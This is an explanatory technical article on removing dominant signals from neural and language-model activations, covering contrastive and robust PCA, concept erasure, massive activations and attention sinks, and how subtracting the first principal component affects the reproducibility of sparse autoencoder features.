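Abid and colleagues tested contrastive PCA on 5,000 images of a handwritten 0 or 1 superimposed on a photograph of grass. The first two principal components mostly described the grass and did not separate the digits. With other grass photographs as the background dataset and α = 2, contrastive PCA separated the images into two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of bikes or sky worked about as well as grass, so the background dataset needs a similar pattern of covariance but doesn't need the same content.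 In neuroscience, recordings of mice running in darkness might serve as the background dataset for recordings of mice running while they view images.

For any positive α, the solution is guaranteed to be an optimal trade-off between the two variances. Any direction with more target variance also has more background variance, and any direction with less background variance also has less target variance. Every direction with this property is the solution for some α. The guarantee doesn't determine which α to use, so the algorithm tries 40 values from 0.1 to 1,000, groups similar results and shows the analyst one from each group. An analyst who chooses the most striking plot should confirm the result on new data.

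### Splitting a table into low-rank and sparse parts

Extreme values can badly distort principal components. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, note that one grossly corrupted entry in a table can move the estimated low-rank part arbitrarily far from the truth. Their alternative, often called robust PCA, splits the table M by solving

minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M

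‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L, which measure the sizes of its independent patterns. Penalising this sum favours a global part with few patterns. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and penalising it favours a local part that is mostly zero. The analyst supplies only the table, without labels or *k*. The theory also sets λ to 1 divided by the square root of the table's longer side, which is 0.01 for 10,000 tokens and 512 units.

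For example, if each column of M is a frame from a fixed surveillance camera, L holds the stationary background and S holds the people walking through it. With neural activity, L might hold the effects of a behavioural state and S brief events in a few units.

Candès and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers both parts exactly with high probability, however large the sparse entries are. The rank of L can grow almost in proportion to the size of the table, and a fixed fraction of the entries of S can be nonzero. But the theorem assumes that L is spread out and that the nonzero entries of S are randomly placed, and many neural recordings don't meet these conditions. If all the nonzero entries of S fell in one column, for instance, they could cancel that column of L, and no method could recover it.

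The equation L + S = M also forces any noise into L or S. When every entry of M contains some noise, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust and Stable Principal Component Pursuit Problems* (Aybat, Goldfarb and Ma, 2013) recommends the stable version that Zhou and colleagues analysed, which allows a small mismatch between L + S and M.

### Is the largest signal the state?

Methods that use a label remove what the label predicts, so they miss any unrecorded state and can remove part of a local feature that coincides with the recorded one. Methods that use variance can remove an unrecorded state, but they can't distinguish it from any other high-variance signal.

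The analyst therefore has to check in each network whether the largest component is the state. The first component closely tracked walking in the flies studied by Aimon, Cheng and colleagues, but the dominant direction in a language model may not reflect a state. With even a few labelled inputs, the analyst can test whether PC1 follows the label and whether the average remainder still differs between states. The four-point example would fail the second test.

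A third option uses labels or measurements but removes only the signals that correlate strongly with them. Tello Ayala and colleagues compare two sets of measurements with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pairs of directions, one in each set, that correlate most strongly. They remove a direction from the first set only if its correlation reaches a threshold τ. In their toy example, four signals have correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 with the reference measurements. Exact erasure discards all four, while a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes only the first two. This method suits an analyst who expects local features to be weakly related to the state, but the result depends on τ, and correlations below τ remain.

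### Choosing how much to remove

Projection requires choosing *k*, the number of components to remove. If *k* is too small, part of the state may remain, and if it is too large, local features may be lost. A common rule is to add components until they cover a set share of the variance, such as the 50% that van der Ben and colleagues used. But the resulting *k* depends more on how the variance is spread across components than on the state. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 holds about 99.9% of the variance, thresholds of 50% and 99% both give *k* = 1. If the variance were spread evenly over 512 directions, the 50% rule would remove 256 of them.

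Held-out data can show how many components are reliable, but setting *k* to that number would also remove reliable local patterns. Schaffer and colleagues, for example, found reliable components after removing behaviour, and these were the patterns they wanted to study. It is better to choose *k* by checking whether the removed components carry the state. If some labels are available, the analyst can increase *k* until a newly trained classifier can no longer predict the state from the remainder of held-out inputs, then check that the local features are similar for neighbouring values of *k*.

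Label-based methods don't need a value for *k*, but they require other choices. The number of classes limits how many directions LEACE removes, so with 18 parts of speech it removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representations. Regression requires choosing lags.

All of these tests need held-out data because most of the guarantees hold automatically on the data used for fitting. If an analyst assigned state labels at random and subtracted each label's mean, the remainder would have exactly zero covariance with the labels, even though the subtraction had removed only chance differences. Zero covariance on new data is much better evidence. *LEACE* erased part of speech from language models, fitting the erasure on about 4.2 million tokens and measuring its effect on another 4.2 million.

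Tokens from the same document resemble one another, as do neighbouring frames of a recording, so it is safer to hold out whole documents or animals than individual tokens or frames. The analyst should also fix the means, weights and directions before applying them to new data. Tello Ayala and colleagues freeze their removal step after one pass over the training set, so that an input's remainder does not depend on the other inputs in its batch.

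### What linear subtraction leaves behind

Linear subtraction can leave clear traces of the state even when it is done correctly. Suppose the state's strength *s* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it produces activity *s* in one unit and *s*² in another. PC1 lies along the first unit, so removing it leaves only *s*². Regressing out *s* leaves the same variation, because *s* and *s*² are uncorrelated here. The remainder still distinguishes zero from nonzero *s*, but not positive from negative.

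This trace matters in a transformer because the later layers are nonlinear and could use it. *LEACE* conjectures that it is infeasible to hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arise. Existing nonlinear methods each target one family of functions and generalise poorly to others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a stronger aim, distributional erasure, which seeks to make activations fully independent of the label.

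Differences in variance also remain after subtraction. Suppose a unit is always 0 in state A, while in state B it is 1 on three inputs out of four and −3 on the fourth. Its mean is 0 in both states, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on squared error or cross-entropy. Yet a threshold at 0.5 identifies the state correctly on 87.5% of inputs if the states are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a random input from one state ranks above a random input from the other. In this example, AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An analyst could equalise the variances by dividing the remainder by its standard deviation in each state, but this would also rescale any local activity that changes with the state.

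Delayed effects are the third kind of trace. If a global state switches at random from one moment to the next and a unit copies the state's previous value, the unit's activity is uncorrelated with the current state. Regressing out only the current state would leave that activity unchanged, and it might look like an independent local feature. The same can happen in text when a phrase affects activations many tokens later.

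### Adding the signal back

An analyst who works on a copy of the activations can discard the global part, but a network that goes on computing may need it, which is why Delisle and Tan add PC1 back. Leaving the mean aside, if v is PC1 and D(x) is the SAE's reconstruction of x, the language model receives

x̂ = D(x − vvᵀx) + vvᵀx

Normalisation makes restoring the global signal more important. Many transformers divide each activation vector by its root mean square before a block processes it. For the vector (100, 1, 1), this turns the two small entries into about 0.017. If an analyst removed the 100 first, the small entries would become about 1.22, or 71 times larger. The next block would then lose the global signal and receive a much larger local one, and any change in the output could come from either.

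To test a local feature, the analyst likewise edits it in the remainder, adds back the original global part, and lets the network continue. The analyst would leave the global part out only to test what the network does without it.

Removing a signal from a running network for good is harder than removing it once, because later layers can recompute it from other information. Erasing it at one layer also changes the activations at every later layer, so directions fitted to the intact network may no longer be right. *LEACE* deals with this by working through the model in order. It fits the erasure at the first layer, applies it, runs the altered activations through to the next layer, and fits the erasure again there.

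## What dominates the activations of a language model?

In most language models that researchers have measured, the largest signal in the middle layers comes from massive activations. These are extreme values in a few dimensions of the residual stream, usually at only a few tokens. They help the attention blocks work and carry little information about the text, so the largest signal in these models is not a behavioural state.

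So far, "global" has meant either large in variance or spread over many units. In a transformer, a signal can also be global in the sense that many later components can read it, even if it accounts for little of the variance.

### How early layers write massive activations

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through two families of open models, Llama and Qwen. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second of 32 layers writes them into the residual stream. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions, so the massive activations persist almost unchanged until layer 31. The feed-forward block there cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the residual stream alone carries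 massive activations through the middle layers, which do not renew them.

A feed-forward block can produce such large numbers because it multiplies two weighted sums of its input. If h is a token's normalised vector, the block's output in an affected dimension *k* is roughly

yₖ ≈ λₖ(s · h)²

Here s is a direction of length 1 and λₖ is the gain of dimension *k*. Sun and colleagues found that a few dimensions in Llama 2 7B have a far larger gain than the rest, and that these dimensions share almost the same s. Suppose two of them have gains of 100 and 50. A token with s · h = 5 produces values of 2,500 and 1,250 in these dimensions, whereas a token with s · h = 0.5 produces only 25 and 12.5. Squaring s · h exaggerates the difference between tokens, and the dimensions spike together in a fixed ratio because they share a direction.

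The first token's vector nearly always lines up with s. An attention block normally mixes in information from earlier tokens, but the first token has no tokens before it, so the block applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards s. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, and the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines can also produce massive activations, because many early attention heads give most of their weight to the token itself and so process it much as they would a first token.

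*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) shows extreme values concentrated at a few tokens in models that use a form of attention that needs less compute in some or all layers. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", these values appeared chiefly at "Summer" and the first full stop.

### Attention sinks

Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. A head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each token up to that point. It turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Because the weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, many heads put most of their weight on one token that has little to do with the text, usually the first. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

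Massive activations make a token suitable as an attention sink because normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries of its vector almost to zero and leaves only the few extreme ones. These keep a fixed ratio, so "Summer" and a full stop end up with nearly the same vector. Their keys and values are therefore nearly constant too. A head can learn queries that match these keys by default, and the attention weight on a sink adds almost the same vector in every text. Sun and colleagues call massive activations implicit parameters because they behave like fixed weights of the model, even though they are activations.

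*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that massive activations cause sinks, because sinks appear in the layers after the first token's vector has collapsed to a nearly fixed direction. This explanation fits standard models, but sinks can also form in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. The largest activation in the standard version was 3,818. Adding a normalisation step at the end of each block cut this to 520, while sinks remained almost as common and the model predicted text slightly better. Turning off weight decay, which discourages large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275, made sinks less common and slightly worsened prediction.

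A model can therefore lose most of its largest signal with no loss of quality, which suggests that the signal does not represent what the model is doing. The size of the signal also depends on the architecture. In a pilot experiment, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that adding a gate to attention cut the average largest value from 74.9 to 36.2. Replacing the residual stream's running sum with a weighted selection of earlier outputs cut it from 97.9 to 38.9, without weakening the sinks. Figures from older open models may not carry over to newer designs.

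### Why one direction holds most of the variance

A few tokens can supply nearly all the variance because variance depends on squared distance from the mean. Suppose a model has 512 units, each with a variance of 1 on ordinary tokens. On one token in a hundred, a single unit takes a value near 1,000 instead of near 0. The spikes add a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, compared with 512 for everything else, so they account for 95% of the total.

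If several dimensions spike together in a fixed ratio, their extreme values lie along one line, so principal component analysis finds one dominant direction. If the dimensions spiked independently, the variance would be divided among more components.

In the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, PC1 explained between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance at a middle layer. Its share rises and falls across layers with the massive activations. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, PC1 explained 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 59% after the third layer and 93% after the fourth. Its share stayed above 85% until the ninth layer, then fell to 45% after the eleventh and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, PC1 never explained more than about 5%, so its dominance is a result of training.

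Delisle and Tan then recomputed the principal components without the first token of each text. These tokens made up little more than 1% of the data.

| Model | All tokens | First token left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without a start marker | 98.2 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 |

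*PC1's share of the variance in per cent, in texts of up to 128 tokens, from Delisle and Tan.*

The first token accounts for almost all of the dominance in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but for very little in the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, probably because later tokens in those models also have very large activations. A result from a related model, Qwen3-8B, supports this explanation. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations that were more than five times as long as the median at one of its early layers, PC1's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. The dominant signal still came from a tiny minority of tokens, but removing only the first token would not have eliminated it.

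PC1's share of the variance also depends on whether each text begins with a start marker. Llama's software normally adds one, and this marker carries the spike. Without it, PC1 held 91% of the variance even after the first token was removed, presumably because other tokens acted as sinks instead. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, PC1 held 77% of the variance with a start marker but only 9% without one.

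Text length can also change the share, because longer texts contain proportionally fewer first tokens. In a separate measurement of Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens, 67% at 512 tokens and 33% at 2,049. The share therefore depends on both the model and the data set, so two studies of the same model can report very different values.

### What the dominant direction encodes

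Delisle and Tan ran a version of the previous section's test of whether PC1 follows a label. They trained simple classifiers to recognise sentiment, topic and emotion from eight models' activations. The full activations gave an average accuracy of 79% to 86%, depending on the model. PC1 alone gave 38% to 40%, close to guessing, and removing PC1 changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

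They also tried to predict several properties of the model's processing. PC1 explained at most 6% of the variation in how uncertain the model was about the next token, whereas the rest of the activation vector explained 60% to 78%. PC1 also explained almost none of the variation in how common the current token was. It instead reflects the length of the activation vector. In Pythia-1.4B, a token's position along PC1 correlated with this length at more than 0.999.

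Delisle and Tan showed that the models' predictions still depend on PC1. When they replaced each token's value along PC1 with the overall average, the prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats (a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms) in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

Using a separate average for each token position, rather than one average for all positions, brought Llama-3.1-8B's loss back to 2.60. GPT-2's loss also recovered almost completely. In these two models, the large value has to be at the right position, but it can be the same in every text. Qwen-2.5-7B's loss stayed at 4.44, plausibly because some of its spikes fall on punctuation, whose position varies from text to text.

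Removing PC1 where an early feed-forward block writes it did even more damage. When Delisle and Tan did this in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose to 10.9 nats, close to the about 11.8 nats expected from guessing evenly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Restoring PC1 at the middle layer barely helped, so the layers in between must depend on it. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, removing PC1 from either of two early blocks hardly changed the loss, so these models do not depend on a single such block.

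### Other broad components

Researchers noticed that some models' activations vary much more in some directions than in others before they understood why. Such models are called anisotropic. Delisle and Tan trace part of this history. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. In 2024, other researchers linked extreme values to attention sinks and found individual weights in early feed-forward blocks that produce the extreme values.

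The mean vector is often closely related to the dominant direction. In Pythia-1.4B, its cosine with PC1 is 0.95. This can happen when a unit spikes on a few tokens, as in the earlier example, where the unit's mean is about 10 although its value is near 0 on 99% of tokens. Subtracting the mean moves the unit's value on those tokens to about −10, and an analyst who looked only at them could mistake this shared offset for a state.

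Token position is another broad influence, but most of the information about it lies outside PC1. PC1 explained 17% to 26% of the variation in the logarithm of token position, while the rest of the vector explained 68% to 95%. An analyst who removes PC1 and compares the start of a conversation with its end could therefore easily mistake the remaining position signal for a change of state.

SAEs reveal more of these broad signals. Training is meant to produce entries that are rarely active, but some are active on a large share of tokens. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, asked whether these dense entries are an accident of training, and found that many come in pairs that point in opposite directions. These SAEs cannot use negative coefficients, so they need two entries to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. At least one of the two may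 be active on almost every token.

When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions that the dense entries span and trained new SAEs, far fewer dense entries formed. This suggests that the entries reflect structure in the model's activations rather than a quirk of one training run. Some dense entries track token position or part of speech, others help regulate the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and others reconstruct a principal component. A search for local features must account for these signals even after PC1 is removed. An entry that is active on most tokens also need not represent a behavioural state, since some dense entries track part of speech, which changes from one word to the next.

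### Signals that many components read

A signal's large variance is a poor guide to how widely the rest of the model uses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tests for wide use directly in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which information becomes available for reasoning and speech once many specialised processes can read it from a shared workspace.

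The researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

This matrix describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ alters the stream at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. It is averaged over 1,000 prompts to find effects that hold across contexts, then combined with the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores. This gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. The workspace at a layer, called the J-space, is the set of all combinations of a few of these directions with positive coefficients. About 25 directions are usually active at once in the layers where the workspace operates, which run from roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

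Later components respond unusually strongly to these directions. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified them about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output directions of single neurons in the preceding block no more than random ones. Certain attention heads also copy workspace content from one token to later ones. When researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations, the model could report it in 54% of trials. Switching off the 1% of heads that best copied this content cut the rate to 9%, but changed the model's preferred next token at only 5% of positions. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the reporting rate.

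Yet the workspace never held more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions could account for. The researchers also split each concept's vector into a workspace part, which held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it. Swapping in the workspace part of a different answer's vector put that answer among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in the rest of the vector, scaled to the same size.

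The 10% figure may be too low for the full workspace. The method gives directions only to concepts that fit into a single token, and in some layers the next feed-forward block amplified certain SAE features more strongly than the workspace directions. The amplification test is also run on one direction at a time, without the rest of the activation. The workspace's share and PC1's share come from different models and different calculations, but the workspace's would have to be many times larger than measured to match PC1's in the open models.

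A signal can also be widely used without being a behavioural state. Many attention heads across many layers read massive activations, but these activations are nearly constant. Workspace content carries much more information and can persist across many tokens, but it can also change quickly. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of eight animals followed by eight colours, colour words dominated the workspace after the first colour. A behavioural state, such as running in the fly, persists through changes of this kind.

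Subtracting the largest principal component from a language model's activations usually removes the sink signal but leaves most of the workspace. Once the few extreme tokens are removed, there may be no dominant direction left to subtract, as in Qwen3-8B. Researchers looking for a state in such a model have to start from differences in behaviour, as work on persona directions does, rather than from component size.

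## Do sparse autoencoders find better features once the dominant direction is removed?

In many language models, the sink signal makes up most of the variance in the middle layers but carries little information about the text. An SAE trained on those activations still has to reconstruct the signal, because training minimises squared error and reconstructing the signal badly would cause most of that error. Delisle and Tan subtracted PC1 before training to see whether the SAE would find better features. In models with a very dominant PC1, the features with the largest effect on the model's predictions became much more reproducible across training runs. Other measures of feature quality changed much less.

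### How reproducible are SAE features?

A random seed sets an SAE's starting weights. If the features belong to the language model, training with another seed should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, and paired each feature with a counterpart in the other SAE. They counted a feature as shared if the pair's cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B the figure was 30%.

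Some features that looked convincing had no counterpart in the other SAE. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a short description predicted its activity well. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is reproducible.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. The type of SAE explains part of the difference from later results. Older SAEs use an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the coefficients. Many newer ones use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

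In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual SAE features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and up to 64 active at once, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Much longer training reduced the latter share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

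When the researchers switched off a random sample of stable features, reconstruction and next-token prediction worsened far more than when they switched off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features responded mostly to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Delisle and Tan found that the most important features often do not recur, although these results seem to support the rule that important features recur and unimportant ones may not.

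### The top 50 features

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on middle-layer activations from ten open models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama models, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Gemma models. The activations came from five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions (3,072 features for GPT-2) and could use 64 of them per token. For most models, they trained five SAEs with different seeds.

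A feature again counted as shared if another run contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. This threshold, an angle of about 45 degrees, would be generous in two dimensions but is very strict in GPT-2's 768, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Delisle and Tan then ranked the features by how much ablating each one raised the language model's prediction loss.

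| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 subtracted | Top 50, PC1-aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 49.0 | 13.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 62.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
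| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |

*Percentage of features shared between training runs, from Delisle and Tan. The third and fourth columns describe ordinary SAEs.*

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. In seven of the ten models, the top 50 features were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. One of the seven, Llama-3.1-70B, had only two SAEs of each kind. In that model, 38% of the top 50 features were shared between runs, compared with 56% of all features. The top-50 figure rose to 84% after the dominant direction was subtracted.

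These seven are also the models in which PC1 accounts for at least 93% of the variance. The same relationship appears within a single model, Pythia-1.4B. PC1 accounts for 93% of its variance at the middle layer but only 11% at the final layer, where ordinary SAEs already shared 96% of their top 50.

### Why each run rebuilds PC1 differently

Suppose the signal to rebuild is a vector of length 100 along PC1, and call that direction *v*. One feature pointing along *v* could rebuild it with a coefficient of 100. Two features could also do it, each tilted 60 degrees away from *v* but towards opposite sides:

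(50, 86.6) + (50, −86.6) = (100, 0)

The first number in each pair is the part along *v*, and the second is the part along a perpendicular direction *u*. The perpendicular parts cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. If a second training run replaced *u* with a direction perpendicular to both *v* and *u*, the reconstruction would still be exact. But each of the second run's two features would have a cosine of only 0.25 with each feature of the first run, so none would count as shared.

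There are infinitely many choices of *u* in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the tilt can vary too. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their coefficients are, so a limit of 64 does not favour any of these solutions over another. Delisle and Tan prove that an isolated signal along one direction has infinitely many exact TopK reconstructions, including pairs of reconstructions whose features are arbitrarily close to perpendicular. Real activations also contain other signals, so the proof shows that this ambiguity is possible but not how much of it occurs.

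The example also shows why these features appear important. Removing one or both leaves a squared error of 10,000. If both are removed, all of the error lies along *v*, but if only one is removed, 7,500 of it lies along *u*, where the ordinary information about the text might be. The language model then receives a large false signal that neither feature was meant to represent.

Delisle and Tan measured each feature's alignment with PC1, which is the squared cosine between the two. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred in another run at the normal rate. Each model had between 38 and 106 features with intermediate alignment, which they call tiles because together they cover PC1. At most 2.6% of tiles recurred. A few dictionaries contained a feature almost perfectly aligned with PC1, and those features recurred every time.

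Tiles made up about 1% of the features in use but accounted for up to 66 times that share of the total ablation damage. To find the source of this damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature that was perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This caused 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole features in GPT-2, and 92% as much in Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of the apparent importance therefore came from broken cancellation rather than from the loss of PC1.

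The result depends on how importance is measured, because setting a tile to zero disrupts the cancellation as much as possible. Delisle and Tan also replaced a feature's value, wherever it was active, with other positive values it takes elsewhere. By this measure, GPT-2's ordinary SAEs already shared 83% of their top 50 features, and subtracting PC1 raised this only to 85%. In Pythia-1.4B, subtracting PC1 still raised the share from 27.5% to 95.5%. The low reproducibility in GPT-2 is therefore largely due to zero ablation, but in Pythia-1.4B it is not.

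Where the massive activations occur also matters. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, excluding the first token of each text from the ranking raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tiles are active almost only at the start marker and account for less of the total importance than in the worst-affected models.

These results are compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who switched off random samples of features, because tiles are so rare that a random sample would contain few of them. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found that more important features tended to be more reproducible, although the rank correlation was only 0.11 to 0.19.

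Gerasimov and colleagues propose a more general form of the same explanation. Individual unstable features rarely matched between runs, but together they spanned a similar space each time. They reproduced this with artificial 32-dimensional data built from 80 features pointing in all directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well. Subtracting PC1 removes one such ambiguity but not any others.

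### The dominance factor

A dominant PC1 also makes an SAE's reconstructions look better than they are. The share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained is a weighted average of its errors along PC1 and outside it. If *w*₁ is PC1's share of the variance,

total error = *w*₁ × (error along PC1) + (1 − *w*₁) × (error outside PC1)

Each error is a fraction of the variance in its own part of the space. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

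error outside PC1 ≈ total error × 1/(1 − *w*₁)

Delisle and Tan call 1/(1 − *w*₁) the dominance factor, where *w*₁ is the share of variance in PC1. Multiplying an SAE's unexplained share of the total variance by this factor approximates its unexplained share of the variance outside PC1. If PC1 holds 90% of the variance, the factor is 10, so an SAE that leaves 2% of the total variance unexplained misses about 20% of the variance outside PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, *w*₁ is 0.9989 and the factor is about 890, so an SAE that explains 99.96% of the total variance can leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all the models they measured.

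Excluding PC1 from the variance can reverse which SAE looks better. By total variance, the SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B looks far better than the one for Gemma-2-9B, which leaves 6.7% unexplained. Outside PC1, the Gemma SAE is better, with 22% unexplained.

The problem also affects some SAEs from other groups. In Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 was typically about twice the total error. In OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the two errors were almost equal, but only because these SAEs first rescale every token's activation to the same length. When Delisle and Tan measured one of them on the original scale, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error.

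Even with these corrections, SAEs explain more variance than principal components do. In GPT-2, the 64 components after PC1 left 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token reduced this to 36%, and an ordinary SAE with 64 active features left 14%.

### What the subtraction improved

Delisle and Tan fix this by training the SAE on what remains after removing PC1, then adding PC1 back. In the seven affected models, top-50 sharing rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The Gemma models had little room for improvement and gained 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

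Removing an arbitrary direction is unlikely to explain even part of this effect, based on a control experiment with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two sets of activations at once. Across four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, subtracting PC1 from both sets raised top-50 sharing from 3–4% to 83–93%, while subtracting a random direction left it at 1–3%.

Reconstruction also improved, though only slightly in most models. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1–2% in the other seven models tested. At tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions aligned with PC1, leaving about one for the rest of the activation. Qwen-2.5-7B improved the most partly because its ordinary tokens were also affected. At those tokens, about 27 of the 64 features went to such directions, compared with about three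 in GPT-2.

The repaired SAE has a small advantage in these comparisons because it passes on PC1's exact value as an extra number. To offset this, Delisle and Tan repeated the test with 63 active features instead of 64. The SAE kept 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen-2.5-7B and between 68% and 80% in three other models.

Better reconstructions also interfered less with the language model's predictions. Replacing Qwen-2.5-7B's activations with an ordinary SAE's output raised its prediction loss by 0.115 nats, compared with 0.065 nats after the repair. In the other models, the repair reduced this increase by 1% to 11%.

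Removing more components did not clearly help. In a small experiment on Pythia-160M, with one million training tokens and two seeds, Delisle and Tan removed up to 50 leading components before training.

| Components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 shared (%) | 4 | 86 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 84 |

*Top-50 sharing in Pythia-160M after removing leading principal components, from Delisle and Tan.*

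Removing the first component produces nearly the whole effect. Removing each further component raises or lowers the count by only a few features, which could be chance with only two runs. These results therefore give no reason to remove more than PC1 in this model. They also don't show whether the later components contained local features worth keeping, because they measure only whether two runs agree.

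### What stayed the same or got worse

The subtraction did not make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. Between 44% and 68% of all features were shared in the repaired SAEs, much as before. The share fell slightly in GPT-2 and the four Pythia models, and rose in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the Gemma models. In the image model DINOv2, where PC1 holds 96% of the variance, the share dropped from 29% to 17%.

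Much of the improvement in the top 50 comes from ranking different features rather than learning better ones. For the last column of the first table, Delisle and Tan kept the ordinary SAE and left every feature with a PC1 alignment of 0.01 or more out of the ranking. This excluded less than 4% of the features in use, and top-50 sharing rose about as much as it did with retraining. The reproducible features were already in the dictionary, ranked below the tiles. They also had smaller effects. In GPT-2, ablating a top-50 feature raised the loss by an average of 0.097 nats in the original ranking, 0.013 with the aligned features excluded, and 0.014 after retraining.

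Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, topic and emotion from 20 SAE features. Averaged over four data sets, the repair changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, though results for single data sets ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.1. This fits the earlier finding that PC1 carries little of the information these classifiers need. An analyst who wants features only for classifying text has little reason to retrain an SAE.

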